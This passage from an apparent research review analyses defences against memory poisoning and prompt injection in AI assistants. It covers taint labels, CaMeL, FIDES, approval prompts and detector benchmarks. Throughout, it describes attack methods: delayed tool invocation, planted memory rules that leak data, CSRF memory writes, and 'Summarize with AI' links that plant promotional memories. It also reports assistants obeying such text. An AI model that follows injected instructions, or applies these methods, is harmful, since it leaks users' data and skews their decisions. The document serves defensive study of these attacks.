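The researchers labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so no attack could arrive through a field wrongly labelled as trusted. This made the test easier than real use, because a vendor doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

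### How long should the block last?

The shortest useful block lasts a single turn, which is one user message and the assistant's response to it. Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* describes one that Rehberger found in November 2023 in Gemini, then called Bard. After reading untrusted material, Gemini would still call its flight, hotel and YouTube extensions in the same turn, but not the Workspace extension, which could open the user's documents and emails. The restriction ended with the turn, so Rehberger wrote an email with instructions for Gemini to follow when the user made their next request. When the user asked about the email and then asked something else, Gemini fetched a document from the user's Drive.

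Rehberger warned that delayed tool invocation would become more serious if Google added an extension that could write data. Gemini's memory tool could write data, and a year later the technique worked on it too. In Embrace The Red's demonstration, Gemini's summary of an uploaded document ends with an offer to tell the user more, and the user's one-word reply triggers the memory write.

A block on memory writes fails if it lasts only for the turn in which outside content enters, because the attacker's text stays in the context afterward. The model processes the whole conversation every time it responds, so a line from an outside document can influence the tenth reply as easily as the first.

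If the block lasts for the rest of the conversation, delayed tool invocation no longer works, because memory writes are already blocked when the user says "yes". Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, tested such a block on a simulated email assistant. In their attack, an email plants an instruction in the assistant's memory that makes it email the user's message to the attacker when the user mentions a sensitive topic such as tax or health. An automated search rewrote the malicious email for up to 40 rounds to get past each defence.

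With the block on, once the assistant had read the inbox, the software ignored all memory updates for the rest of the session. The table shows how often the whole attack succeeded when the user raised the sensitive topic 100 sessions after the malicious email. Each figure comes from 60 runs.

| How the assistant stores memories | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no defence | Gemini 3.1 Pro, block on | GPT-5-mini, no defence | GPT-5-mini, block on |
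|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of saved entries | 85% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| Facts that a second model extracts | 80% | 5% | 85% | 0% |
| Searchable past conversations | 85% | 5% | 80% | 0% |
| Past conversations kept in the context | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The two 5% results are odd, because blocking all writes should leave nothing in memory to activate later. They may not have come from memory. Gemini also leaked data in 5% of runs when it had no memory and no defence, perhaps because it read the attacker's email again in the later session.

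Das and colleagues blocked the memory tool. For the assistant that searches past conversations, they also stopped adding the marked conversation to the search index. Commercial assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini need this too, because they can draw on past chats. If a vendor disables only the memory tool, a later conversation can still retrieve the attacker's text from the old one.

A conversation-level block is enough only if no outside content has ever reached memory. Vendors deliberately let some in, such as flight dates from a connected inbox, and other entries may predate the block. Suppose an assistant once saved a supplier's new bank details from an email. A month later, in a conversation with no outside material, it reads that entry and records in a new note that the user now pays the supplier through that account. The software detects nothing untrusted in the conversation, so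 it saves the new note as trusted.

To prevent this, the label has to stay on the stored entry and pass to every conversation that retrieves it. Das and colleagues also tested persistent labels, but used them to block sending email rather than saving memories. With those labels, the attack failed in every configuration. A vendor could use the same labels to refuse new memories.

The software has to label an entry's origin when it writes the entry, because the text may not show it later. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes several ways untrusted content can lose its label. The agent may paraphrase a web page, so the result looks like the agent's own note. A trusted tool may repeat text that an attacker fed into it. An attacker may also plant several entries that seem to confirm the same fact. Louck tested these attacks on eight models. Defences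 that judged an entry by its content, or by a record of what it derived from, let through up to 68% of the attacks. Louck's own design, which fixes the label by origin and limits what untrusted entries can cause the agent to do, let none through. Louck also built the tested versions of the competing defences, so an independent test would be valuable.

The model must not be able to remove the label either, because an attacker could write text that persuades the model to declare that text safe. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) proposes a defence in which only a procedure outside the model can remove the label.

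A serious drawback of persistent labels is that they spread. In 2024, ChatGPT's software put all of a user's memories into every conversation, so a single untrusted entry would have marked every later conversation as untrusted, and ChatGPT could never have saved anything again. *AgentKernel* (2026) raises the same problem for any system that gives a whole session one label, and proposes a separate label for each memory. That helps when the assistant retrieves only a few relevant entries, as ChatGPT now does. But once an untrusted entry is in the context, anything the model writes might draw on it, so the software still has to treat the output as untrusted.

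### What did OpenAI's block miss?

Radware found that OpenAI had barred ChatGPT from using memory after a connector had been used in the same conversation. A second measure prevented ChatGPT from opening an attacker's web addresses if they came from memory.

The block on memory writes lasted long enough to stop delayed tool invocation, but only connectors triggered it. Radware's shared file involved no connector, so ChatGPT could still save the attacker's rules to memory.

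In the reverse order, memory first and then a connector, an entry already in memory could send ChatGPT to the attacker's email. This gave the attacker no new way to write to memory, so even a perfect block on writes would not have protected anyone whose memory was already poisoned. OpenAI could have closed the gap by barring connectors in any chat that had used memory, but people who keep memory on would then rarely be able to use their connected apps.

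Labels on outside content have to last beyond a single conversation to handle cases like the planted rule to save sensitive information. A new chat might contain no outside content except that rule, so a block that checked only for files and connectors would have allowed the writes.

A complete block would have had to cover every route researchers have used to get outside text into an assistant's memory. The table lists these routes and whether a block triggered only by connectors would have stopped each write.

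| Route | Reported case | Would a connector-only block stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Document read through a connector | Rehberger's first ChatGPT report, 2024 | Yes |
| Uploaded image | The same report | No |
| Uploaded or shared file | Radware on ChatGPT, Embrace The Red on Gemini | No |
| Web page that a separate model reads for ChatGPT | Tenable, 2024 | No. The separate model's answer has to keep the page's label |
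| Link that fills in the user's prompt | Tenable, 2025 | No. The text appears to come from the user |
| Memory that is already poisoned | Radware's rule to save sensitive information | No. The entry has to keep its label |
| Automatic summary of a session | Unit 42's test of Amazon's Bedrock Agents | No. The summary has to take on the label of the session |

The reported December 2025 fix concerns links, so it is unclear whether OpenAI has also blocked attacks through uploaded files. OpenAI's help page on Lockdown Mode, its strict security setting, still warns that instructions in an uploaded file can affect how ChatGPT behaves.

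### What would complete labelling guarantee?

If the labels are complete, outside text provably cannot write to memory directly. Das and colleagues give a short proof that their labels stop the assistant from sending data to an attacker, and the same reasoning works for memory writes. Outside text can directly cause a write only if it is in the context when the model calls the memory tool. It can get there only through a source that the software marks as untrusted or through a stored entry with an untrusted label. In both cases, the software marks the conversation before the call and refuses all writes from then until the conversation ends.

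This reasoning would hold even if the attacker controlled every word the model produced. It depends entirely on the surrounding software, in three ways.

Louck explicitly assumes that the labels are correct and bases each one on the channel through which the text arrived, never on the text's own description of itself. The software therefore has to verify that a message on a trusted channel came from the named sender. If the vendor forgets to label even one route, the proof fails, as happened with the shared file in ChatGPT.

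Background processes, such as ChatGPT's synthesis of past chats, have to follow the rule too. If one of those chats contains a malicious web page, a summary of them all is untrusted under the strict rule. OpenAI could leave marked chats out or summarise them separately. Either way, it would have to keep each chat's label for as long as it keeps the chat. Das and colleagues exclude this problem from their guarantee, which does not hold if an agent turns untrusted content into a memory with a trusted label.

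Finally, every write has to pass through the check. In the Claude Code case, a malicious package changed the memory files directly, so a check on the memory tool would not have stopped it. Zha and Wang make a similar assumption about reads of stored files. They report that their defence blocked every attack they demonstrated on one open-source agent, but they give no figures for how much it slows the agent.

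Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, went further and had a computer check their proofs. In their design, the main model gets a reference to each untrusted memory instead of readable text, and the content becomes available only after a person or another model confirms it. They prove that hidden content can affect the agent only through what the confirmation screen displays. But they, too, assume that the source labels are correct, so every route still needs to be labeled.

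Even a perfect label records only where an entry came from. Jiang and colleagues stress that a trusted entry can still be false, since users can be wrong about things they type themselves.

### Can CaMeL or FIDES allow more without losing security?

A simple block stops all memory writes once a single web page has entered the conversation, including writes the user would have wanted. Two designs try to avoid this by keeping outside text away from the model that makes the decisions.

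In CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, a planning model turns the user's request into a complete program before it sees any outside text. A separate model, which has no tools, then reads that text and extracts the values the program needs. Suppose a user asks the assistant to remember the flight date in an airline's email. The program finds the email, extracts the date and saves it. An instruction hidden in the email can change the date but can't add another memory, because the program is already fixed. The planning model needs each tool's output format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL worked reasonably well only after the researchers added a description of that format for every tool.

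CaMeL appears very secure but rather limited in the tasks it can complete. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested CaMeL's released code on AgentDojo and reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw itself completed 59 of the tasks and let 4 attacks through. The developers of SecureClaw, a competing system, ran the comparison and had to adapt CaMeL to their setup, so the figures may understate CaMeL's performance.

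The gap may be wider on tasks where the next step depends on what the agent finds along the way. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests such tasks. GPT-4o without a defence completed about half of them even under attack, and every defended GPT-4o agent did much worse. Jiang and colleagues cite a score of zero for CaMeL on this benchmark.

Saving memories is often like these harder tasks. An assistant that saves useful details without being asked decides what to save after reading the material, whereas CaMeL's planning model has to decide beforehand. CaMeL could store a flight date on request, but it probably could not detect on its own that the airline had moved the flight and update the user's memory.

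FIDES, the Microsoft design that Costa and colleagues tested, lets the model plan one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted data, the software stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The conversation therefore stays trusted, and the model can pass the data to another tool without reading it. If the model needs information from the content, it can query a separate model that has no tools, and it can limit the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no, which leaves little room for a hidden instruction.

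This keeps the agent more useful in most areas. The table shows the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed without an attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 75% | 70% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, label checks on | 37% | 73% | 37.5% | 20% |
| FIDES, label checks on | 59% | 41% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES did worse on travel tasks because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, it completed 68% of them. Both models are now old, so a current one would probably lose less performance.

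For memory, the main advantage of FIDES is that it separates the decision to save something from the content saved. When the user asks the assistant to remember a flight date from an email, FIDES can treat the request as trusted even though the date is untrusted. One policy that Costa and colleagues consider allows a tool call as long as trusted input led to it, even if the call includes untrusted data. Under that policy, an email can't trigger a memory write, but a forged email can still supply a false date. A stricter policy would also require the content to be trusted, which would block real dates as well as false ones. FIDES can enforce either policy, but the vendor has to decide whether the assistant should save facts from outside content.

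The same distinction affects how far the AgentDojo results apply to memory. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted 3 successful attacks on FIDES with label checks on, and 14 and 20 on the other two designs. Costa and colleagues inspected these cases and discounted all of them, partly because some attacks had altered a text without changing which actions the agent took. That's a fair way to count attacks that aim to hijack an agent, but a memory attack may only need to alter a sentence.

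### What do the labels miss?

Pasted text is an obvious gap. Costa and colleagues treat the user's messages as trusted by default, so if someone copies a web page into the chat box, any instructions hidden in it count as the user's own words. Jiang and colleagues trust only what the user types directly or has confirmed. An app can usually detect pasting, so a vendor could follow the same rule. But people also paste their own notes, or lists of preferences when they switch assistants, so the rule would block many legitimate memories too.

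Users can also carry false information into a new chat themselves. Someone might read a false claim in the assistant's summary of a web page, then open a new chat and type a request to remember it. Because the user wrote the request, no label would show where the claim came from.

Outside text can also influence what the assistant saves without supplying any of the words. Suppose a user asks an assistant to compare the reviews of two hotels and remember the better one. A note naming either hotel would be harmless and could consist entirely of words from the user's request, but a fake review could determine which hotel the assistant saves. The simple conversation-level block prevents this because it refuses every write after the reviews arrive. FIDES might not, because a policy could accept a yes-or-no answer about untrusted text on the grounds that it can hardly carry an instruction. In this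 case, one such answer is enough for the attacker to control which hotel is saved.

Costa and colleagues acknowledge that their formal guarantee covers data that moves directly from one place to another, but not this indirect influence. They considered a stronger guarantee and judged that it would forbid too much. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to track what agents do, also concludes that unsafe behaviour can come from influence as well as from copied content.

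*Ghost in the Agent* (Wen, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that searches the records of an agent's work for outside content that the agent paraphrased, that influenced a decision, or that reached a later session through memory. On 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks, it detected this influence substantially better than FIDES did. But because it analyzes records after the event, it could help a vendor find a bad memory but not block the write.

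### Forged requests to the memory service

Stopping some attacks takes ordinary web security rather than taint tracking. The security company LayerX reported one such attack soon after OpenAI released its ChatGPT Atlas browser. A user who is logged in to ChatGPT follows a link to a malicious page, which makes the browser send ChatGPT a request that automatically includes the user's login details. ChatGPT's servers accept the request as the user's own and save the attacker's instructions to memory. In LayerX's demonstration, ChatGPT later added code from the attacker's server to a program the user had asked it to write.

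This attack is called cross-site request forgery, or CSRF, and is much older than AI assistants. In SC Media's *ChatGPT Atlas hit by tainted memories exploit*, LayerX's head of security research describes it as "a standard CSRF chained to a memory write". LayerX said the flaw affected ChatGPT users in any browser, but considered Atlas users more exposed because Atlas keeps them logged in by default and stopped only 6 of the 103 malicious pages in LayerX's tests.

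LayerX withheld the technical details, so it isn't clear whether the forged request went straight to the memory store or was disguised as a message from the user. Labels on outside text would not help in either case, because a direct request would bypass the model and any conversation that could be marked, and the software would label a disguised message as the user's. The standard remedy is to check that a request came from the vendor's own site, for example with a secret code that other sites can't read. OpenAI made a similar change in 2025 to links that submitted a ready-made prompt. LayerX reported the Atlas flaw to OpenAI but does not mention a fix.

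### Does Lockdown Mode restrict memory?

OpenAI offers an optional setting, Lockdown Mode, for people who handle sensitive data. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* calls the setting "deterministic", meaning that fixed rules apply whatever the model outputs. It was first available to organisations such as businesses and schools, and some personal accounts can now use it too.

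Lockdown Mode does not stop memory writes, because it leaves memory and file uploads unchanged, according to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*. The setting is meant to keep data from getting out, so it limits the requests that ChatGPT can send to other services. It also blocks some outside content by turning off agent mode and deep research and, on personal accounts, by blocking live access to outside services where that access conflicts with its protections. But ChatGPT can still read uploaded files and stored copies of web pages, and OpenAI warns that both may contain injected instructions. A shared file like Radware's could therefore still reach ChatGPT while memory is on, so users who want to rule out a memory write have to turn memory off separately.

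## Does asking the user to approve each memory solve the problem?

A label can show that a memory came from outside, but not whether the user wants it, so the assistant could ask. Asking would help most in cases that labels handle badly, such as a flight date from an airline's email or a list of preferences pasted from another assistant. But it works only if people read the question and can recognise a bad entry. In the largest test so far, which used a programming assistant, most people approved a plainly dangerous request.

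### Telling the user afterwards, or asking first

Assistants mostly notify the user after saving a memory. Popular Science describes a small "Memory updated" message in ChatGPT that opens the stored memories when clicked. According to Microsoft, Copilot Chat shows a notice with the same words, and Gemini has one too. The entry is already in memory when the notice appears, so the attack succeeds if the user overlooks the notice or doesn't click it. Notices may also be getting rarer. AI Toolbox's *How to Manage ChatGPT Memory* (2026), a software vendor's guide, reports that ChatGPT rarely confirms saving a memory. That would fit OpenAI's move to background synthesis, which has no reply to attach a notice to.

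ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all have some version of a review page, which lists what the assistant remembers and lets the user delete entries. An attacker can get past it only if the user never opens the page or the planted entry looks ordinary among the others. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* claims that a sizeable share of users never look, though it gives no figure. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, users have to go through six menus to reach the list.

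The page also has to be complete, but Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* reports that OpenAI acknowledges ChatGPT's memory summary may not show everything. Microsoft advises people to delete any memories they don't remember creating. This works for a list the user mostly dictated, but much less well when the assistant compiles the list itself. According to itelio's *Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot*, Copilot now builds memories for business users from emails, chats and meeting transcripts, so users won't remember creating them.

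If the assistant asks for confirmation, it shows the user each proposed entry and stores it only if she accepts. An attack then succeeds only if the entry looks harmless or the user clicks without reading. The confirmation has to be a button outside the chat, because delayed tool invocation can use a "yes" that the user typed in reply to something else to trigger the write. None of the four big assistants appears to ask before each memory write, though Gemini asks before some other risky actions.

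### Microsoft's study of "Summarize with AI" buttons

In February 2026, Microsoft published evidence that ordinary companies were already trying to plant promotional memories in people's AI assistants. Its researchers spent 60 days reviewing links to AI services that appeared in email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts intended to do this, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services.

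The links typically sit behind a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website, and some companies also send them by email. Clicking one opens the reader's assistant with a prompt already in the input box. The prompt contains a request to summarize the article, followed by an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or as the place to go for some topic. The most aggressive prompts put whole paragraphs of marketing copy into memory, including product features and selling points.

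Every case involved a real business rather than a criminal group, and one of the businesses sold security products. The practice didn't take much skill. Microsoft traced it to free tools such as CiteMET, a package of ready-made code for these buttons, and to website plugins. Their makers market them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

Microsoft is careful to call these attempts. It counted prompts, and doesn't report how many people clicked or how many memories an assistant stored. It also says that the effect varied between assistants and changed over time. Fifty prompts could have reached a few hundred people or several million, and the sample excludes any button that nobody emailed. Microsoft's examples of harm, such as a finance chief who signs a large contract on a biased recommendation, are invented. The study is good evidence that companies want to do this and can do it cheaply,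 but it doesn't show how many assistants now hold such entries.

Microsoft says it protects its own products by filtering out known injection patterns, separating the user's instructions from outside content, letting users see and delete memories, and monitoring for new patterns. It also says that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour, but it does not say how many or which protection was responsible.

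### Why a rule based on origin struggles here

A pre-filled link puts a company's request where the user's instructions go, so software that protects against outside content by separating it from the user's instructions may still label the request as trusted.

A block that starts when outside content arrives may also start too late. The prompts in Microsoft's study are instructions for the assistant to read a page and remember the company. The assistant could save the memory before it loads the page and triggers the block.

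Some readers may also want the memory that the prompt would create. In Search Engine Land's *AI buttons*, Casey Markee, a consultant to food bloggers, compares a visible "remember this site" button to a bookmark. The memory affects only the person who clicked, who can edit the prompt before sending it. His example of good use is a button on a cod recipe page that sends a prompt to summarise the page and associate the site with expertise in air fryer cod recipes for future reference. This is almost the same request as in one of the prompts that Microsoft counts as poisoning, which tells an assistant to remember a health service as a "source of expertise for future reference".

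Markee objects to hidden instructions, and he is right that a visible button is different, but the button's label also has to make the request clear. Someone who clicks "Summarize with AI" has asked only for a summary, even if the rest of the request is readable in the text box.

### Do assistants wait for the user to press send?

The mildest remedy is to let a link fill in the prompt but leave the user to send it. ChatGPT seems to have worked this way since 2025, when OpenAI fixed a problem with links that Tenable had reported. In an undated forum post, *It's Dead Jim?*, someone who used ChatGPT as a browser search engine complains that a link now only fills the box. In *ChatGPT Auto Submit Query*, eeriemyxi (2026) offers a script that restores automatic sending and says that ChatGPT lacks it for security reasons. So at least a few people dislike the extra step enough to remove the protection.

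Copilot was slower to change. *Reprompt*, by the data security company Varonis, reports that Copilot ran a link's text as if the user had typed it and pressed Enter. Windows Central (2026) dates the report to August 2025 and the patch to 13 January 2026. The same weakness then turned up in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. The Cloud Security Alliance describes SearchLeak, a chain of attacks that began with text in a link and could extract a victim's emails. Microsoft rated that flaw critical and fixed it.

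Anthropic, too, has had to fix its apps one at a time. Claude's website waited for the user to press Enter, but Oasis Security's *PromptFiction* reports that a link could open Claude Desktop and submit a prompt the user never fully saw. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.1.2321. Gemini may be less exposed because, according to a user's post, *Set prompt to aistudio via url query parameter*, Chrome passes prompts from its address bar to Gemini in a request header, which an ordinary link cannot set.

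Waiting for the user to approve a prompt protects her only if the prompt box shows everything the model will receive. The box on Claude's website once didn't, so Oasis Security could hide instructions in it inside HTML tags. In *agent_ui*, Barmase describes more general protections in the code editor Zed. Zed strips invisible control characters from pre-filled prompts and collapses long runs of blank lines, which could push an instruction out of view. It also warns the user to review the prompt, and its code no longer lets outside links submit one.

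Claude Code labels prompts that come from external links. According to Anthropic, a line under the input box reads "Prompt from an external link" until the user sends or clears the text. For prompts over 1,000 characters, the label also includes the length and an instruction to scroll through the whole text. But the label is only for the user, and once she presses Enter, the session has the same permissions as any other.

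According to Anthropic, when a link attaches a folder, Claude Desktop treats the folder as untrusted and asks for confirmation, even if the user has trusted it before. A vendor could treat a link's request to save a memory the same way or refuse it outright, but no assistant is known to do either.

Refusing the memory write looks like the better choice. The software put the text in the box, so it knows where it came from. It should keep refusing for the rest of the conversation, as with other outside text. A reader who wants her assistant to remember a recipe site can open a new chat and type one sentence asking it to.

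Few people would miss the feature, judging by one food blog whose most used AI buttons don't need lasting memory. Markee reports that the top buttons on the recipe pages of Leite's Culinaria were for ingredient substitutions (5,416 clicks), scaling a recipe (1,640), dietary changes (1,531) and summaries (745).

### How often do people refuse?

For everything else, the vendor would have to rely on users reading each approval prompt. The best data come from Claude Code, which used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts.

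That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe and people should approve them. So Anthropic ran an experiment, using a research vendor to recruit 1,053 paid testers. The testers knew they were in a coding study but weren't told which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier, which automatically reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers approved and let through only 6 that testers refused.

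There are two reasons to discount this somewhat. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing the prompts with its own classifier. The testers were in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so they may have been less careful than people working on their own projects.

It's also unclear how well the result carries over to memory. A proposed memory is a sentence in ordinary language, which is much easier to read than a shell command. Users reject 39% of the work plans Claude Code presents, which are also in ordinary language. But people often reject a plan because they want something done differently, so the rejection rate doesn't show that they would notice an attack. And while a dangerous command looks dangerous to someone who reads it, a malicious memory can look as harmless as "The user trusts this site for health information."

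If people reviewed memories as badly as the testers reviewed commands, confirmation would stop few attacks. An attack that now plants its entry half the time would still succeed about 43% of the time (0.5 × 0.864).

Anthropic is moving away from asking users to confirm actions. On 22 October 2026 it announced that automated checks would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It hasn't said whether those checks cover memory writes.

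### Asking about every memory, or only the risky ones

Confirming every write has the advantage of covering every category of memory. But an assistant that saves details unprompted would have to ask constantly, and the Claude Code experiment suggests that each question makes the next one less useful. Confirmation also fits badly with ChatGPT's background synthesis, which revises many memories together. The user would have to approve a list of small edits long after the conversations they came from.

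In August 2026, the security company Forcepoint proposed asking users for approval less often. Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection* describes a risk score that software would calculate for each memory before storing it.

| Signal | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Source | An unknown web page is high risk, a company wiki low | No fixed number |
| Wording meant to shape later behaviour | "From now on" | +30 |
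| A contact, domain or vendor the organisation hasn't seen before | A new support address | +30 |
| Conflict with an existing memory | A second "official" travel provider | +40, and the software holds the entry until the user confirms it |
| Sensitive subject | Payment instructions, bank details, VPN settings, emergency or security contacts, vendors | +20, whatever the source |

The software can reject a memory with a high score, quarantine it, mark it as untrusted or ask the user about it. Most harmless notes would go through without a question. Anthropic already uses the same idea for links that small apps inside Claude try to open. According to *Opening external links from MCP Apps*, approved destinations open immediately and all others bring up a confirmation.

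Forcepoint's proposal is a sketch, and Faizan reports no test of how many attacks it catches or how many good memories it holds back. The published demonstration code uses simpler rules, which can easily hold back good memories. A memory gets 25 points if the user hasn't confirmed it and another 25 if it contains a word such as "booking" or "contact", and the agent refuses to use any memory that scores 50. It would therefore refuse to use an unconfirmed note that "the hotel booking is for 12 May".

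The wording signal has the opposite weakness. An assistant usually rewrites what it reads before saving it, so "from now on, always recommend this provider" may become "ABC is the recommended provider". If the software scores only the rewritten entry, it will miss the telltale phrase.

Even so, asking only about risky entries is probably the better design. Users should pay more attention to each question if they see fewer of them, although even the testers who had seen few prompts missed more than four in five dangerous commands. The prompt also needs to include information the user can check, which "Save this memory?" does not. It could show the supplier's current bank account, the proposed new one and the email the new one came from. Such prompts may well work better than Claude Code's, but that needs testing.

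Approval prompts would still do little to stop attacks that deceive the user herself. A user who believes a forged email from her supplier wants the assistant to save the new account number, so she will approve it however carefully she reads the prompt. For payments, the prompt should therefore tell her to check the change with the supplier by phone, using a number she already had.

The list of sensitive subjects also matters, because an attacker will target whatever it leaves out. Forcepoint's list, written for businesses, leaves out health, so the false medical history that Radware planted in ChatGPT would not have counted as sensitive.

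## Can filters or trained models tell a poisoned memory from a real one?

A vendor can have software judge each memory instead of asking the user. Filters and specially trained models catch many planted memories that read like commands, but they often miss plain false statements, which can look just like true ones. Some recent models resist prompt injection very well in their developers' tests, but those tests cover prompt injection in general, and a model that does well may still save a false fact.

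### Screening the text or training the model

A filter, also called a detector, can screen a web page or email before the assistant's model reads it, or it can screen a candidate memory, which is an entry the assistant is about to store. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, includes three filters that screen candidate memories. One searches the entry for telltale phrases, one uses a language model to decide whether to admit it, and one combines fixed rules with a language model that cleans the entry before the agent stores it.

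The other approach is to train the assistant's own model, or tell it in the system prompt, not to follow instructions in outside text. This takes less compute than running a second model on every document, but the attacker's text can influence the model that decides whether to follow it.

### How often do attacks reach memory?

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark that measures whether an attack gets into an agent's memory and whether it affects later responses. It has 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones across seven kinds of task, including email, web browsing and running code. In an attack case, the agent gets an ordinary request along with outside material that contains planted text. After the session, a separate language model checks the agent's memory for the entry the attacker wanted, counting a paraphrase as a match. The researchers then start a new session with a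 related question and check whether the agent's response follows the planted entry.

The tests covered OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. In the table, "stored" is the share of attacks that put the entry into memory, and "used later" is the share of those entries that affected the new session.

| Planted text | OpenClaw, stored | OpenClaw, used later | Hermes, stored | Hermes, used later |
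|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to remember something | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Command that waits for the user to say "yes" | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Claim repeated so that a summary keeps it | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| False record of a past success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Bad step in a learned procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |
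| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

The whole attack has about a 5% chance of working on OpenClaw and a 43% chance on Hermes. These figures come from multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results.

Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to how freely each agent writes and retrieves memories. Hermes has a looser rule about what to save, and it condenses its memory at only 2,200 characters, a limit that outside text can easily reach. It also puts its stored memories into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a poisoned entry is there even when it isn't needed. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent calls a search tool. The same features are meant to make Hermes better at long tasks, so the researchers see a conflict between useful memory and safe memory. That seems right, but because the two agents differ in several ways, the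 comparison can't show how much a stricter saving rule alone would help.

### How many attacks do detectors catch?

The researchers also ran four prompt-injection detectors on the incoming text, then retrained or adapted three of them for memory poisoning. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that a detector flags. The first three attacks in the previous table are "overt" because they contain commands or suspicious repetition, and the other three are "disguised" because they look like ordinary information.

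| Detector | All attacks caught | False positive rate | Overt attacks caught | Disguised attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 5.33% | 48.33% | 46.66% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 8.67% | 72.78% | 43.33% |
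| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 2.67% | 74.45% | 42.34% |

PromptArmor did best by a wide margin, but it still missed more than half of the disguised attacks. It also takes the most compute to run, because it uses a model with 70 billion parameters to read every text, compared with 86 million for PIGuard.

Retraining mostly traded one kind of error for another. PIGuard caught many more disguised attacks but slightly fewer overt ones, and it flagged sixteen times as many harmless texts. PromptArmor made more of both kinds of error. CommandSans improved, largely because it had been flagging almost half of all harmless texts, but it still flagged 8.67% of them after retraining.

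According to Dash and colleagues, the weakness is structural, so more training data won't fix it. A detector can learn to flag phrases like "remember for future sessions" in outside text, but a plausible false fact contains no such phrase. Making the detector stricter about facts will also make it flag more true ones.

Yet PromptArmor caught 42.5% of the disguised attacks with few false alarms, so many of them must have had something recognisable about them, possibly their subject. In one of the benchmark's examples, a document states that re-entering Wi-Fi credentials on an unfamiliar website is standard procedure. A careful reader would be suspicious of that, however matter-of-fact the wording. An attack meant to make the assistant favour a particular hotel doesn't need to mention passwords, so it may be harder to recognise.

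The study has limits that could make its numbers too high or too low. Another model might store more or less than GPT-OSS-120B did. For email, Slack and web tasks, the researchers gave the agent the text directly instead of having it fetch the material with its tools, as it would in real use. The text came in a labelled block with an instruction to treat it as untrusted, which may have made the agent more careful than usual. A language model wrote the attacks from templates, and they were never revised to get past the detectors, so a persistent attacker would probably do better.

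### What does a 1% false positive rate mean at scale?

A detector that wrongly flags one harmless text in a hundred sounds accurate, but nearly everything an assistant reads is harmless. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that assistants read 1,000,000 outside items and 100 of them are poisoned. At PromptArmor's rates:

- Poisoned items caught: 100 × 0.6767 ≈ 68
- Poisoned items missed: 100 − 68 = 32
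- Harmless items blocked: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

The detector would flag 10,067 items, and only about 1 in 148 would be an attack. For half of the flagged items to be attacks, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.007%, or one harmless item in 15,000.

The 1% figure is also uncertain. Every false positive rate in the table is a multiple of one in 300, which suggests that the researchers tested around 300 harmless texts rather than all 2,997. If so, PromptArmor wrongly flagged three of them, and its true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 3%, or 2,000 to 30,000 blocked items in the example.

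The result depends heavily on how common attacks are. If 1 item in 100 were poisoned, the same detector would catch 6,767 attacks and block 9,900 harmless items, so about two in five flagged items would be real attacks. A filter is therefore more useful where attacks are concentrated than across a whole inbox. Links with a ready-made prompt may be one such place.

A vendor can also choose what happens when the filter flags an email. If the filter hides the email from the assistant, the user can't get a summary of it. If it only stops the assistant from saving memories after reading the email, a false alarm means losing a note that the user may never have needed. Asking the user to approve flagged items seems like a poor choice, because at these rates she would see around 147 harmless ones for every attack. In Anthropic's experiment, people were already approving dangerous commands after seeing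 far fewer prompts than that.

### Why do plain falsehoods get through?

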